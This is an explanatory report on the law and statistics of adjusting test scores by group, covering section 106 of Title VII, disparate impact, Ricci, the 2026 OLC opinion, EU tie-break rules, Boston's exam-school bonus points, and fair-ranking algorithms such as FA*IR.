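Congress ended within-group scoring with section 106 of the Civil Rights Act of 1991, now part of Title VII, the employment chapter of the Civil Rights Act of 1964. The section bars anyone who selects or refers people for jobs or promotions from adjusting the scores of "employment related tests", using different cut-offs, or otherwise altering the results on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin.

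In effect, the law sets the limit on bonuses at zero. It rules out both the Employment Service's full adjustment and the slightly smaller one that the National Research Council's committee had thought easier to defend. In 2001 a federal appeals court wrote, in *Chicago Firefighters Local 2 v. City of Chicago*, that adding ten points to every Black candidate's score would be illegal. In 2006 another court held, in *Dean v. City of Shreveport*, that a city had broken the law by separating civil service exam scores by race and sex, because this amounted to using different cut-offs. Courts have made an exception for physical tests. They have let employers require thirty push-ups from men and fourteen from women, reasoning that the two standards are equally hard to meet.

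### The same answers, two totals

*Is Algorithmic Affirmative Action Legal?* (Bent, 2020) uses an imaginary city to show how far the ban reaches. The city promotes firefighters to captain using a written test and a field test, which have always counted equally. The city then finds that the written test predicts success well for white candidates but not for others, while the field test does the opposite. So it counts the written test as 75 percent of the total for white candidates and 25 percent for everyone else.

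A candidate who scores 80 on the written test and 60 in the field has a total of 70 with equal weights. With the new weights, the total is 0.75 × 80 + 0.25 × 60 = 75 if the candidate is white, and 0.25 × 80 + 0.75 × 60 = 65 if not. A candidate who scores 60 on the written test and 80 in the field gets 65 if white and 75 if not.

The new weights need not favour either group overall, and if the city's evidence is right, they help it pick better captains from both. They are still illegal because a candidate's total depends on race. Section 106 is therefore stricter than a limit on transfers. It also prohibits group-specific scoring that moves no places between groups.

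A machine-learning model that is given each candidate's race can learn such weights without anyone choosing them. Other designers train a separate model for each group, set a separate threshold for each, or move the groups' scores part of the way towards each other. All of these methods make a person's result depend on group membership, so section 106 prohibits them if the software counts as an "employment related test". The statute does not define the phrase. Software that scores résumés does the same job as an exam, although the applicant doesn't sit one, because it turns facts about a person into a number used to decide who goes forward. Bent calls the question of whether such software is a test the final statutory hurdle for algorithms that take race into account.

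Removing race from the inputs does not remove the gap, because other data about a person are correlated with race. Bent cites a Reuters report on a recruiting tool, since abandoned by Amazon, that systematically scored men above women. He considers trying to build colourblind algorithms futile.

### The pressure to reduce gaps

The 1991 Act also added disparate-impact liability, which had worried employers since *Griggs*, to the text of Title VII. A worker must first show that a particular practice, such as a test, screens out one group more than another. The employer must then show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. If it does, the worker can still win by identifying another practice that would serve the employer as well with a smaller gap between groups, and that the employer refuses to adopt.

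The four-fifths rule comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four federal agencies issued in 1978 to set out when they would treat a gap in selection rates as serious. If an employer failed the rule, the agencies would generally expect it to prove that its selection test was valid. Raghavan and Kim, in *Limitations of the "Four-Fifths Rule" and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness*, explain that the rule was only ever a guide to enforcement, although software developers often treat it as the legal definition of discrimination. Courts have generally declined to use it to decide whether a practice has a disparate impact.

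One reason is that the rule ignores how many people are involved, so a single place can change the result, as in the school example. Even in larger pools, it can flag a gap that may be due to luck. In one of Raghavan and Kim's examples, a firm hires 30 of 100 male applicants and 20 of 100 female applicants, so the women's rate is 67 percent of the men's. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 10 percent of the time, which is above the usual 5 percent threshold for statistical significance. The rule can also miss a real difference. If an employer hires 50 percent of 2,000 men and 45 percent of 2,000 women, the women's rate is 90 percent of the men's, which passes the rule, but chance would produce such a gap less than once in 500 times.

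Section 106 and the four-fifths rule are hard to satisfy together when groups score very differently. Suppose average scores are one standard deviation apart, as they were for Black and white applicants on the Employment Service's test, and both groups' scores follow bell curves of equal width. If an employer selects the top fifth of white applicants, Black applicants would need a bonus of about 0.85 standard deviations for their selection rate to reach 80 percent of the white rate, and section 106 forbids any bonus. With one cut-off for everybody, the ratio reaches 80 percent only if the cut-off is so low that about 96 percent of white applicants pass, and the test then does little screening. The employer can otherwise prove that the test is valid, change it, or stop using it.

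### New Haven's firefighters

In 2003 the city of New Haven, Connecticut, gave written and oral exams to firefighters who wanted promotion. Among candidates for lieutenant, 25 of 43 white firefighters passed, as did 6 of 19 Black and 3 of 15 Hispanic firefighters. The Black pass rate was 54 percent of the white rate. Only the top ten were eligible for the eight vacancies, and all ten were white. The city threw out the results because it feared a disparate-impact suit. Seventeen white firefighters and one Hispanic firefighter sued.

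In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled five to four for the firefighters, holding that discarding the test results because of the candidates' race was itself intentional discrimination. An employer may do this only if it has a "strong basis in evidence" that it would otherwise lose a disparate-impact case. A large gap in pass rates is not enough, because an employer would win that case if its test was job-related and there was no equally good alternative.

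The Court also applied section 106. The written exam counted for 60 percent of the total, and one witness had suggested 30 percent, which would have brought some Black candidates into contention. The Court said that changing the weight after the exam could well have been an illegal alteration of the results. It took the same view of banding, which treats all scores within a range as equal, if the city had adopted it after seeing who would benefit. But it left employers free to consider, before giving a test, how to design it so that people of every race have a fair opportunity.

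Much of the legal argument over algorithms concerns which side of this line they fall on. A designer can use data on race while training a model, penalising it for large gaps between groups, and then deploy a model that never receives an applicant's race. The same formula and cut-off apply to everyone, and the designer fixes both before anyone applies, much as an employer designs an exam. An opponent can reply that the designer chose the formula because of its racial results, and that New Haven broke the law by making a decision on that basis.

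Choosing among equally accurate models is easier to defend. Suppose two résumé screeners predict performance equally well, but one selects 30 percent of men and 20 percent of women and the other selects 27 percent and 23 percent. Switching to the second raises the ratio of women's to men's selection rates from 67 to 85 percent without losing accuracy. A worker could also point to the second screener as an alternative at the third step of a disparate-impact case. However, some men who would have passed the first screener fail the second, and they could argue that the employer chose it because it selects fewer men. Legal scholars disagree about how much *Ricci* threatens such methods.

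### Harvard and the question of remedy

In *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), the Supreme Court held that admissions programmes at Harvard and the University of North Carolina that gave weight to an applicant's race violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. They also violated Title VI of the 1964 Act, which bans racial discrimination in programmes that receive federal money. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that "college admissions are zero-sum", so a benefit to some applicants must disadvantage others. He cited a finding that Harvard's use of race had reduced the number of Asian Americans it admitted by 11.1 percent. The Court also objected that the programmes had no logical end point and used arbitrary racial categories, such as "Asian" and "Hispanic".

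The case sharpened the conflict in employment law by narrowing the reasons that can justify a racial preference, but it did not settle the conflict, because neither Title VII nor disparate impact was at issue. The Court accepted remedying specific, identified discrimination that broke the law as a justification. A gap in test results does not by itself show that anyone broke the law, so an employer who responds to one with a preference has a weaker justification than before.

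### The 2026 opinion

In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop enforcing disparate-impact liability. In December 2025 the Justice Department published a rule removing that liability from its Title VI regulations. The department reasoned that Title VI prohibits only intentional discrimination and that Congress had never added disparate impact to it.

Congress did add disparate-impact liability to Title VII, so the administration needed a different argument there. The Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, made that argument on June 9, 2026, in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026). It was responding to a question from Andrea Lucas, chair of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII. The office concluded that the EEOC's guidelines were unconstitutional, but that Title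 VII itself could be constitutional if read more narrowly.

The office starts from the premise that nearly every job requirement affects some groups more than others. If a gap alone can put an employer at legal risk, and the only protection is an expensive study, the easiest way to stay safe is to manage results by race. The Constitution forbids the government to discriminate by race, so the government may not push private employers to do so either. The office's main example is New Haven, which discriminated to avoid a lawsuit it would probably have won.

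To remove the pressure, the office would treat disparate impact only as a way to detect hidden intentional discrimination. It would presume that aptitude tests, background checks and similar requirements are job-related, and hold an employer liable only for an irrational or arbitrary practice. A worker would have to prove that the particular practice caused the gap and that an alternative with a smaller gap was equally effective, counting its costs. The worker would lose if the alternative's equal effectiveness was reasonably debatable.

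Under the 1978 guidelines, an employer that justified a test by its correlation with job performance had to document 34 "essential" items, and the office argues that the typical employer finds them incomprehensible. Under the opinion, a test that predicted performance barely better than chance could pass if its connection to the job was plausible. The third condition would also exclude most alternatives that cost anything, including the minimum-score rule that the National Research Council's committee examined.

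The opinion creates a problem for employers choosing among equally accurate models. The office holds that even a race-neutral measure is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to change the racial balance, but also that an employer who refuses an equally effective alternative with a smaller gap invites the inference that it intends to discriminate. An employer seems to violate the first principle if it switches to the second résumé screener to shrink a racial gap, and invites the inference of intent if it does not switch. The office does not say how an employer can avoid both problems.

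### The critics' reply

In a guide to the opinion, the National Women's Law Center (2026), an advocacy group, responds that the law has never punished employers for statistics alone. An employer whose practice produces a gap between groups still wins if the practice is justified. The center adds that removing a bad requirement helps people of every race. For instance, a firm that stops rejecting applicants for missed student-loan payments opens its jobs to everyone with a poor credit record.

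Former leaders of the EEOC also published a rebuttal, summarised in the law firm Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026). They point out that since 1964 Title VII has prohibited practices that "deprive or tend to deprive" people of job opportunities, wording that does not mention motive. They also object that the office relies on Justice Antonin Scalia's concurring opinion in *Ricci*, which no other justice joined, and that it offers no evidence that employers respond to the rule by making race-based decisions. One of them, Charlotte Burrows, argues in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026) that disparate impact is one of the few existing tools for holding employers to account when an automated hiring system rejects qualified people for reasons nobody can explain.

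The critics have the stronger argument about the statute. The 1991 Act requires the employer to demonstrate business necessity, and Congress wrote that provision to undo *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio*, a 1989 decision that had left the burden of persuasion with workers. Presuming that tests are job-related shifts much of that burden back to workers. The constitutional argument is harder to dismiss, because the Supreme Court has warned that liability for disparities alone could push employers towards quotas, and in *Ricci* it expressly left the constitutional question open. The strength of that pressure in practice is a factual question, and one city's decision in 2003 is weak evidence of it. The critics' claim that employers can safely rely on the business-necessity defence would also be stronger with evidence on what that defence costs employers.

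### After the opinion

The opinion does not bind courts, change the statute, or protect employers from private lawsuits or state agencies. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) reported that the opinion made it harder for employers to decide whether to keep checking their hiring tools for gaps. But the EEOC, the federal agency most likely to bring disparate-impact cases, had already stopped enforcing those claims before the opinion appeared, according to the National Law Review, and its enforcement plan of June 4 formally put intentional discrimination first.

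On June 29 the EEOC (2026) voted to rescind its 1979 guidelines on voluntary affirmative action because, it said, Title VII gives every individual the same protection. The guidelines had let employers adopt temporary, limited preferences to correct the effects of their own practices. DirectEmployers (2026), an employers' association, warned that firms could no longer defend later preferences by claiming good-faith reliance on the guidelines. Two Supreme Court decisions that allowed some voluntary plans still stand. In one, *Johnson v. Transportation Agency* (1987), a California county had promoted a woman with an interview score of 73 over a man with 75.

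In October the agency voted to rescind its 2012 guidance on applicants with criminal records (Colvin, 2026, *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance*). In December it voted two to one to stop requiring large companies to report their workers' race and sex by job category (NPR, 2026, *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule*). Its staff had used these reports for six decades to look for signs of discrimination. The agency also wants to rescind the 1978 guidelines, including the four-fifths rule. This is one of ten planned actions on its regulatory agenda, which is only a statement of intent (National Law Review, 2026, *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda*). Without the guidelines, courts could still use the four-fifths ratio as a rough guide, because their authority to hear these cases comes from the statute.

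### Europe's tie-break

European Union law also requires equal treatment, but it allows an exception. Article 157(4) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union lets member states give specific advantages to the underrepresented sex at work, and directives from 2000 contain similar clauses for race, religion, disability, age and sexual orientation. Any such measure must be proportionate, meaning it must suit its aim and go no further than necessary. The EU's Court of Justice has worked out most of the limits in cases about women in public jobs.

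In *Kalanke* (1995), two equally qualified candidates applied to manage a section of the parks department in Bremen, Germany. A local law automatically gave the post to the woman because women were underrepresented at that level. The European Court of Justice struck the rule down because the priority was unconditional. Two years later, in *Marschall*, it upheld a rule from North Rhine-Westphalia that also gave equally qualified women priority for promotion, but made an exception when reasons specific to a male candidate tilted the balance in his favour. The Court accepted this preference partly because employers tend to promote men over equally qualified women out of prejudice about women's roles, so equal qualifications do not give equal chances.

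*Abrahamsson* (2000) concerned a Swedish rule that let universities appoint a sufficiently qualified candidate of the underrepresented sex over a better-qualified one, unless the gap in qualifications was so large that the appointment would not be objective. The University of Gothenburg used the rule to give a professorship to a woman whom its selection board had ranked below a man. The Court rejected the rule. It allowed a preference only between candidates of equal or "substantially equivalent" merit, and only after an objective assessment of each person's situation.

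European law therefore allows almost no score gap in the final choice of whom to hire. If the school example from the start were a hiring decision, neither American employment law nor the European rule would let the employer prefer the applicant with 75 to the one with 85 because of group membership. But when candidates tie, a European employer may openly count sex in a woman's favour, within limits, while section 106 forbids American employers to change test results by sex at all.

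A tie-break can move more places when the employer measures merit less finely. Ties are rare on a 100-point scale. But if an employer treats every score from 75 to 89 as equal, the applicants with 85, 82, 80 and 75 all tie for the last two places in the school example. A preference for group B then gives group B both places, and someone with 75 is chosen ahead of someone with 85. Wide bands can therefore allow the gap in merit that *Abrahamsson* rules out. A British employment tribunal ruled on such a case in 2019, when the UK still applied EU law. Police in Cheshire had treated all 127 candidates who passed an interview as equally qualified and then preferred those from underrepresented groups. The tribunal did not believe that all 127 were of equal merit, and it found that the force had discriminated against a white heterosexual man.

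Software that broke every tie in favour of women would have a similar problem to Bremen's automatic rule, because nobody would look for reasons that favoured a particular man.

The Court gives governments more room before the final choice. In *Badeck* (2000) it approved a law in the German state of Hesse that reserved at least half of the training places for women in certain occupations and guaranteed interviews to qualified women. In *Lommers* (2002) it let a Dutch ministry reserve subsidised nursery places for its female staff, provided that single fathers could get them on the same terms. But the EFTA Court, which applies parallel rules in Norway, ruled in 2003 that Norway could not reserve academic posts for women.

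Race has played little part in these cases, so the limits on racial preferences in hiring are less certain. The Court applied the same test to religion in *Cresco* (2019), where Austria gave a paid holiday on Good Friday only to members of four churches. It found that this went further than necessary, because workers of other faiths also had festivals that were not public holidays.

The newest EU legislation, a 2022 directive, turns the permitted preference into a duty for some companies. It set a target for large listed companies to have members of the underrepresented sex in 40 percent of non-executive board seats, or 33 percent of all board seats, by June 30, 2026. A company that falls short must compare candidates by clear criteria fixed in advance. When two are equally qualified, it must give priority to the one from the underrepresented sex, unless weightier legal reasons favour the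 other. A rejected candidate can ask to see the criteria and the comparison.

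## Bonus points at Boston's exam schools

The American ban on adjusting test scores by race or sex applies to employers, not schools, and doesn't cover adjustments for poverty or address. Boston's public school district has made such adjustments at its three "exam schools": the John D. O'Bryant School, which specialises in mathematics and science, Boston Latin Academy and Boston Latin School. Together they invite about 1,000 seventh graders a year. A 1975 court order required them to reserve 35 percent of their places for underrepresented minorities, until a later lawsuit ended the reservation.

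By 2020 the schools were choosing students from the whole city by grades and an entrance exam. Black and Hispanic students made up 72 percent of the district but got about a third of the invitations. In 2021, after a one-year pandemic plan that used zip codes, the city's School Committee approved a new formula that did not mention race.

### Tiers and points together

An applicant's base score is out of 100, with up to 70 points for grades and up to 30 for a test. The first students admitted under the formula, in 2022, competed on grades alone. The district then adds bonus points to the base score. A student from a school where at least 40 percent of pupils are economically disadvantaged got 10 points, and a student who was homeless, in state care or living in public housing got 15. No student could get both. In an example that Boston Public Schools gives parents, a homeless student earns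 18.9 points from the test and 57.2 from grades, and the bonus raises the student's score from 76.1 to 91.1.

Students compete for most places only against others from similar neighbourhoods. The district sorted the city's census tracts into eight tiers, from the poorest (tier 1) to the best-off (tier 8), and aimed to give each tier an eighth of the invitations. A tier's allotment is a minimum share and the added points are a bonus. Either tool can produce the same result as the other, but Boston used both.

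Each tier contains the same number of children, but not the same number of applicants. In 2023, tier 3 had 111 eligible applicants and tier 8 had 272 (Clarkson, 2023, *SY23-24 Exam School Invitation Summary*). All the eligible applicants in tier 3 got invitations, and the tier's unused invitations went to other tiers. Fewer than half of the applicants in tier 8 got an invitation.

The table shows those numbers alongside the lowest score that won a place at Boston Latin School and the changes that Superintendent Mary Skipper proposed the following January. The cutoffs and new bonuses come from Skipper (2024), *Updated Exam School Admissions Policy Modification Recommendation*.

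| Tier | Applicants, 2023 | Invited to any exam school | Latin School cutoff | School bonus from 2024 (was 10) | Cutoff if the new bonus had applied in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 125 | 124 | 83.7 | 8 | 82.7 |
| 2 | 131 | 128 | 86.1 | 10 | 87.1 |
| 3 | 111 | 111 | 73.5 | 9 | 77.1 |
| 4 | 141 | 128 | 83.8 | 5 | 82.0 |
| 5 | 131 | 128 | 86.0 | 4 | 81.3 |
| 6 | 182 | 127 | 94.4 | 8 | 93.0 |
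| 7 | 262 | 127 | 100.2 | 4 | 97.9 |
| 8 | 272 | 127 | 99.1 | 2 | 97.6 |

### How a perfect score fell short

The cutoff for Boston Latin School in tier 7 was 100.2, so a student with the 10-point bonus needed a base score of 90.2. Nobody can get a base score of 100.2, so all 60 tier 7 students the school invited must have had a bonus.

Suppose a school has q places for a tier and the bonus is b points. An applicant with a perfect score of 100 and no bonus misses a place once q applicants with the bonus who want that school score above 100 − b before the bonus is added. In tier 7, q was 60 and b was usually 10. About 176 applicants in that tier had a bonus of one kind or the other, so this required only a third of them to score above 90. The formula fixed the size of the bonus but did not limit its effect on other applicants, which depended on how many people received it and how well they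 scored.

The bonus mattered most in the better-off tiers. In tiers 1 to 5, at least nine in ten applicants were invited to one of the schools, and the points mainly affected which one. In tier 8, about a third of applicants had a bonus, and they received 54 percent of the invitations. Roughly three in four applicants with a bonus were invited, compared with one in three without. Because each tier had a nearly fixed number of places, applicants who gained a place through the bonus took it almost entirely from other children in the same tier.

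The effects of tiers and bonuses also add up. In tier 3, a student with the 10-point bonus could enter Boston Latin School with a base score of 63.5, which is 36.7 points below what a tier 7 student without a bonus needed. The difference between the tiers' cutoffs accounts for 26.7 of those points and the bonus for the other 10. With the 15-point bonus, the total gap is 41.7 points. The bonuses had also helped push up the tier 7 cutoff, so the two parts are not independent. A limit on the bonus alone is therefore a poor guide to the largest score gap that the whole policy can produce.

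Attaching the points to schools also made the choice of school matter more. One father told the School Committee that parents begin "school shopping" as early as the fifth grade, according to WBUR's *Boston School Committee approves changes to exam school admissions*. At the Lyndon K-8 School, whose pupils got no school bonus, 58 percent of applicants were invited to an exam school in 2020 and 24 percent in 2023. Over the same period the rate for all the district's schools rose from 32 to 78 percent, mostly because the district had stopped counting applicants with low grades. Lyndon's fall may be due partly to the tiers its pupils live in, and not only to the lack of a bonus.

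### The 2024 repair

Skipper considered five alternatives before settling on one, according to the Shah Foundation's *Last Night at School Committee* (2023). In each tier, the district would take the average base score of students from schools below the 40 percent poverty line, subtract the average for students from schools above it, and use the difference as the bonus, up to a maximum of 10:

bonus in tier t = min(10, average at other schools in t − average at high-poverty schools in t)

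The first bonuses used one year of scores, and later ones would use an average over several years. The 15 points for housing and state care did not change.

Like the Employment Service's conversion tables, this removes the whole average gap between two groups, here kinds of school within a neighbourhood tier, but only up to a cap. The new bonuses vary irregularly across tiers, with 4 points in tier 5 and 8 in tier 6, as one would expect from averages over small groups. The ninth-grade groups were so small that the differences varied widely, and Skipper applied the seventh-grade figures there instead.

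The district reran the 2023 competition with the new points. The cutoff at Boston Latin School fell in six of the eight tiers, and in tier 7 it fell to 97.9, within reach of a student without a bonus. Skipper also checked how well the points reached the students they were meant for. In 2023, 408 students who were not economically disadvantaged received 10 points because of the school they attended, and 351 of them got an invitation. Under the new rule, 30 of the 351 would lose their invitations. Another 29 students were economically disadvantaged but got no points because their schools were too well-off. Sixteen of them won a place, and the new rule would raise that number only to 19.

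The repair achieved the district's main goal. In the 2024 round, all 11 applicants with a perfect score got into their first-choice school, according to the Dorchester Reporter's *New data drive review of city exam school admissions*. The repair could do little about the difference between tiers, because a smaller bonus changes who gets a place within a tier, while the numbers of places and applicants determine the tier's invitation rate. That year, every applicant in tier 1 got an invitation, compared with 62 percent in tier 7 and 46 percent in tier 8.

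### Why equal points are not equal help

Giving two groups the same average score does not guarantee them equal chances at the cutoff. Paul Sackett and Steffanie Wilk made this point about employment tests in a 1994 article on score adjustment, which Portland State University's *Personnel Selection, Placement, and Classification* outlines for students. The effect of a bonus depends on how widely scores vary within each group. If the lower-scoring group's scores vary less, a gap in selection rates can remain after the adjustment.

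Suppose the higher-scoring group's scores form a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The other group averages m lower and has a standard deviation of s. If the cutoff is c above the first group's average, the bonus that gives both groups the same selection rate is

b = m + (1 − s)c

With equal spreads, s is 1 and a bonus of m works at any cutoff. If s is 0.8 and the school takes the top tenth of the first group, c is about 1.28 and the bonus must be m + 0.26. With a bonus of only m, the school would take 10 percent of the first group and about 5.5 percent of the other, which would fail the four-fifths rule badly. If the school takes the top half of the first group instead, c is zero and a bonus of m is enough. If the lower-scoring group is more spread out, with s at 1.2, a bonus of m is too large at the top-tenth cutoff, and the school takes about 14 percent of that group.

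Any score gap that remains between groups has a larger effect on their relative pass rates when selection is more competitive. Sackett and Wilk calculated that when half of the majority group passes, the groups' average scores can differ by a quarter of a standard deviation before the four-fifths rule flags the result, but when a tenth passes, about half that difference is enough.

Another problem is that Boston's scores stop at 100. So many tier 8 applicants were near the maximum that the cutoffs for the most and least selective of the three schools were only two points apart, at 99.1 and 97.1. In tier 2 they were 86.1 and 64.8. A ten-point bonus was five times the gap between these cutoffs in tier 8, but less than half the gap in tier 2. The 2024 repair helps because it gives tier 8 only 2 points, but it is still based on averages and doesn't account for spread.

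### Who got in

Clarkson lists invitations by race up to 2023, and the Dorchester Reporter's *Policy, history on exam schools put BPS at risk vs. US priorities* lists them for 2025. By then the district had merged the eight tiers into four. Boston Public Schools' *Exam Schools Tier Map* describes the merger as a way to simplify the policy and reduce differences between nearby areas.

| Share of seventh-grade invitations | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2025 |
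|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | citywide score | zip codes | eight tiers, grades only | eight tiers, grades and test | four tiers, smaller school bonus |
| Black | 13% | 23% | 24% | 22% | 15% |
| Hispanic | 21% | 23% | 26% | 29% | 26% |
| Asian | 21% | 18% | 21% | 18% | 20% |
| White | 40% | 31% | 25% | 24% | 32% |
| Economically disadvantaged | 35% | 43% | 45% | 49% | 43% |

By 2025 Black students had lost most of their gain, while Hispanic and economically disadvantaged students had kept more of theirs. It is hard to say which change caused this, because between 2022 and 2025 the district brought back a test, cut the school bonus and merged the tiers. Applications also rose by 47.6 percent from the six poorest tiers and fell by 26.3 percent from the two best-off tiers. Will Austin, an education consultant and Boston Latin graduate, thinks families in the top tiers had come to see admission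 as "more or less a raffle" and applied elsewhere.

The effect of the newer admission rules on academic results is also uncertain. Scores on the state's standardised tests fell at all three schools between 2019 and 2024, and they fell further among seventh and eighth graders, who had entered under the newer rules, than among tenth graders, who had not. At Boston Latin Academy only 39 percent of seventh graders met the state's expectations in math. Skipper blamed the pandemic, which had hit the younger students at an earlier age, and said that the number of students leaving the schools had not changed much. Comparing the grades cannot separate the effect of the pandemic from that of the rules, so nobody has a reliable estimate of how much, if at all, the rules lowered scores.

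Some parents wanted the tiers to reflect the number of applicants, which would even out admission rates. In a simulation described in the Dorchester Reporter's *Exam school review sets stage for more admission ‘tweaks’*, this change would have raised the white share by five percentage points and lowered the Black share by up to four. These parents and the district disagreed about the reference pool, since the district wanted the schools to look like the city's children and the parents wanted each applicant to have a similar chance.

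### The 2025 vote and the lawsuit

In November 2025 the School Committee voted four to two to end the school bonus. It also cut the housing bonus from 15 points to 10. The Shah Foundation's *Last Night at School Committee* (2025) says this was meant to match the bonus to the observed difference in scores. The first 20 percent of places at each school now go to the highest scorers in the city, and the tiers share the rest.

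The citywide places limit the transfer in a way that no cap on points could, because at least a fifth of the places no longer depend on the tiers' cutoffs, however far apart those drift. At Boston Latin School, which has about 456 seventh-grade places, the citywide round fills about 91, so a student with a perfect score misses out in that round only if about 90 others do as well or better. The order of the rounds also matters, as it did for the school with five places and one reserved. If the tiers went first, the citywide places would go mostly to strong applicants left over from the best-off tier. Because the citywide round goes first, it takes many of those applicants out of the competition before their tier's places are filled.

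The district's simulations put the Black share of invitations under the new rules at 15 percent and the white share at 33 percent. These shares are nearly the same as in the class that entered in 2025, which was 15 percent Black and 32 percent white. WBUR instead compared them with 20 and 27 percent under the existing policy, which suggests that the vote would hurt Black students. The simulations also showed fewer places for students with disabilities and English learners. The new rules first applied to students entering in the fall of 2026, and Skipper asked the committee to keep them unchanged for at least three years.

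Stephen Alkins, who voted against the change, called the schools gateways that had long shut out the students who now make up most of the district. Rachel Skerritt, a former head of Boston Latin School, voted for it. She argued that the schools teach an accelerated curriculum and that the longer-term answer is to raise academic standards across the district. Austin has suggested avoiding the choice by enlarging the O'Bryant school and admitting more students.

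Meanwhile, a group of parents was challenging the tiers in court. The Pacific Legal Foundation's *Boston Parent Coalition for Academic Excellence v. Boston School Committee* (2025) argues that the committee used "racial proxies" to reduce the number of white and Asian students. The group had already sued over the zip-code plan and lost in a federal appeals court, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in December 2024.

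Judge William Young dismissed the second suit on March 19, 2026. He wrote that both plans "are indisputably facially race-neutral", as K-12 Dive reported, and that the earlier ruling bound him. LCW's *Court Dismisses Challenge to Boston Exam School Admissions Policy* (2026) adds that the appeals court had compared invitations with the city's school-age children, not with the applicants. By that measure, white and Asian students were still overrepresented under the zip-code plan, even though they had lost places. The parents' lawyers said they would appeal. A Philadelphia case may encourage them. According to the plaintiffs' lawyers in that case, a different appeals court ruled in February that there was enough evidence of an intent to discriminate in a similar change to admissions.

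### Choosing a bonus, and detecting one

Boston derived its 2024 bonuses from average gaps and saw only afterwards what shares they produced. A designer who starts from a target share can instead calculate the smallest bonus that reaches it. If only group B gets a bonus, the bonus needed to give it m of k places is the (k − m + 1)th best score in group A minus the mth best score in B. The first of these scores belongs to the best A applicant who must be rejected. In the school with four places, giving two to B takes a bonus of 85 − 75 = 10 points, the same as before.

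This no longer works with several overlapping groups, because points for low income change how many places go to students with disabilities, and vice versa. Gale and Marian, who measured the gaps in New York admissions, use past data to search for a set of additive bonuses that brings the groups' shares of places as close as possible to their shares of the applicant pool. Bonuses fitted to last year's applicants can still miss those targets with this year's applicants, for the same reasons as in Boston.

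Boston publishes its bonus points, but an institution may publish only a ranking. *Explaining Rankings with Hidden Group Bonuses* (Yan, Shetiya and colleagues, 2026) studies how an outsider could infer from the ranking and the candidates' test scores whether a bonus was used and how large it was, without knowing who belongs to which group. Its example has eight university applicants with two scores each.

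| Published rank | Entrance test | SAT | 2 × test + SAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.1 | 7.8 | 24.0 |
| 2 | 7.2 | 8.6 | 23.0 |
| 3 | 9.8 | 2.0 | 21.6 |
| 4 | 6.0 | 3.2 | 15.2 |
| 5 | 3.7 | 7.1 | 14.5 |
| 6 | 5.1 | 8.0 | 18.2 |
| 7 | 6.9 | 4.2 | 18.0 |
| 8 | 4.5 | 3.5 | 12.5 |

The applicant ranked fourth scored lower on both tests than the one ranked seventh, and the applicant ranked fifth scored lower on both than the one ranked sixth. No positive weights on the two tests can produce that order, so something else must have affected the ranking. In the example, the university counted the entrance test double and added 5 points for underprivileged applicants, who ranked fourth, fifth and eighth.

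Different adjustments can produce this ranking. With these weights, the fifth applicant overtakes the sixth only if the bonus exceeds 18.2 − 14.5 = 3.7, and the eighth stays behind the seventh only if it is below 18.0 − 12.5 = 5.5. Any bonus between these values gives the same list. The eighth applicant would be last with or without a bonus, so an auditor cannot tell whether they received one. A penalty of 4 points on the sixth and seventh applicants would also produce the same order.

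The researchers' first algorithm searches for an explanation by taking a set of weights, ranking everyone without bonuses, and finding the largest set of candidates who are already in the published order relative to each other. Here six of the eight candidates are, which leaves the fourth and fifth as the likely bonus recipients. The algorithm repeats this for every set of weights that gives a different ranking. The number of different rankings is limited because two candidates change places only at weights where their scores tie.

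The number of steps still grows very fast, roughly as n to the power 2d + 1 for n candidates and d test scores. With 1,000 candidates and two tests, that is about 10¹⁵ steps. Yan and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-hard in general, so no efficient method exists for every case unless a central conjecture in computer science is false. In practice they use a standard optimisation solver, which handled a real data set of about 300,000 records for one or two bonus groups.

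An auditor could use the method to check whether an institution followed a rule that every member of a group must get the same bonus. If no single bonus per group fits the ranking, the institution broke the rule or used something other than a weighted sum of the scores. A good fit is weaker evidence that the institution followed the rule. The method has to limit the number of groups and recipients, because separate bonuses for every candidate could reproduce any ranking.

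## Ranking algorithms that cap how far a candidate can be pushed down

Boston could cap its bonus points, but the cap did not control how many places an applicant lost because of them. Computer scientists who work on ranked lists, such as a recruiter's search results, have tried to control that loss more directly. They start with the list in score order, require a minimum number of people from one group near the top, and then measure or limit how far this pushes everyone else down.

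### A minimum that allows for luck

*FA\*IR* (Zehlike, Bonchi and colleagues, 2017) proposed a minimum representation for the underrepresented group at every depth of a list, because nobody knows where a reader will stop. For example, a search for "economist" on XING, a job network used mostly in German-speaking countries, returned 10 percent women in the top ten and 27 percent in the top forty.

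A fixed share at every depth would be impossible to meet, since one person cannot be 40 percent female. The rule instead compares the list with one made by chance. Imagine filling each position by tossing a biased coin, which gives the position to the favoured group (the "protected group") with probability p, the target share. The chance of getting x or fewer protected people in the first n positions is

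F(x; n, p) = Σ C(n, j) pʲ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ, summed over j from 0 to x

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j positions out of n. The list fails at depth n if this chance is no greater than a significance level α, which the researchers set at 0.1. So a list fails only if the coin would produce so few protected people at most one time in ten.

If the target is 40 percent, the chance that the first n positions include no protected person is 0.6ⁿ, which is 0.13 for four positions and 0.08 for five. The rule therefore doesn't require a protected person in the top four, but it requires one by the fifth position and a second by the ninth.

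| Minimum number of protected people in the | top 4 | top 5 | top 7 | top 9 | top 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target 40% | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Target 50% | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Target 60% | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Target 70% | 2 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 6 |

The "economist" search returned a woman first and then nine men, so with a 40 percent target it passes at the fifth position and fails at the ninth. A search for "copywriter" had its only woman in seventh place, so it fails at the fifth.

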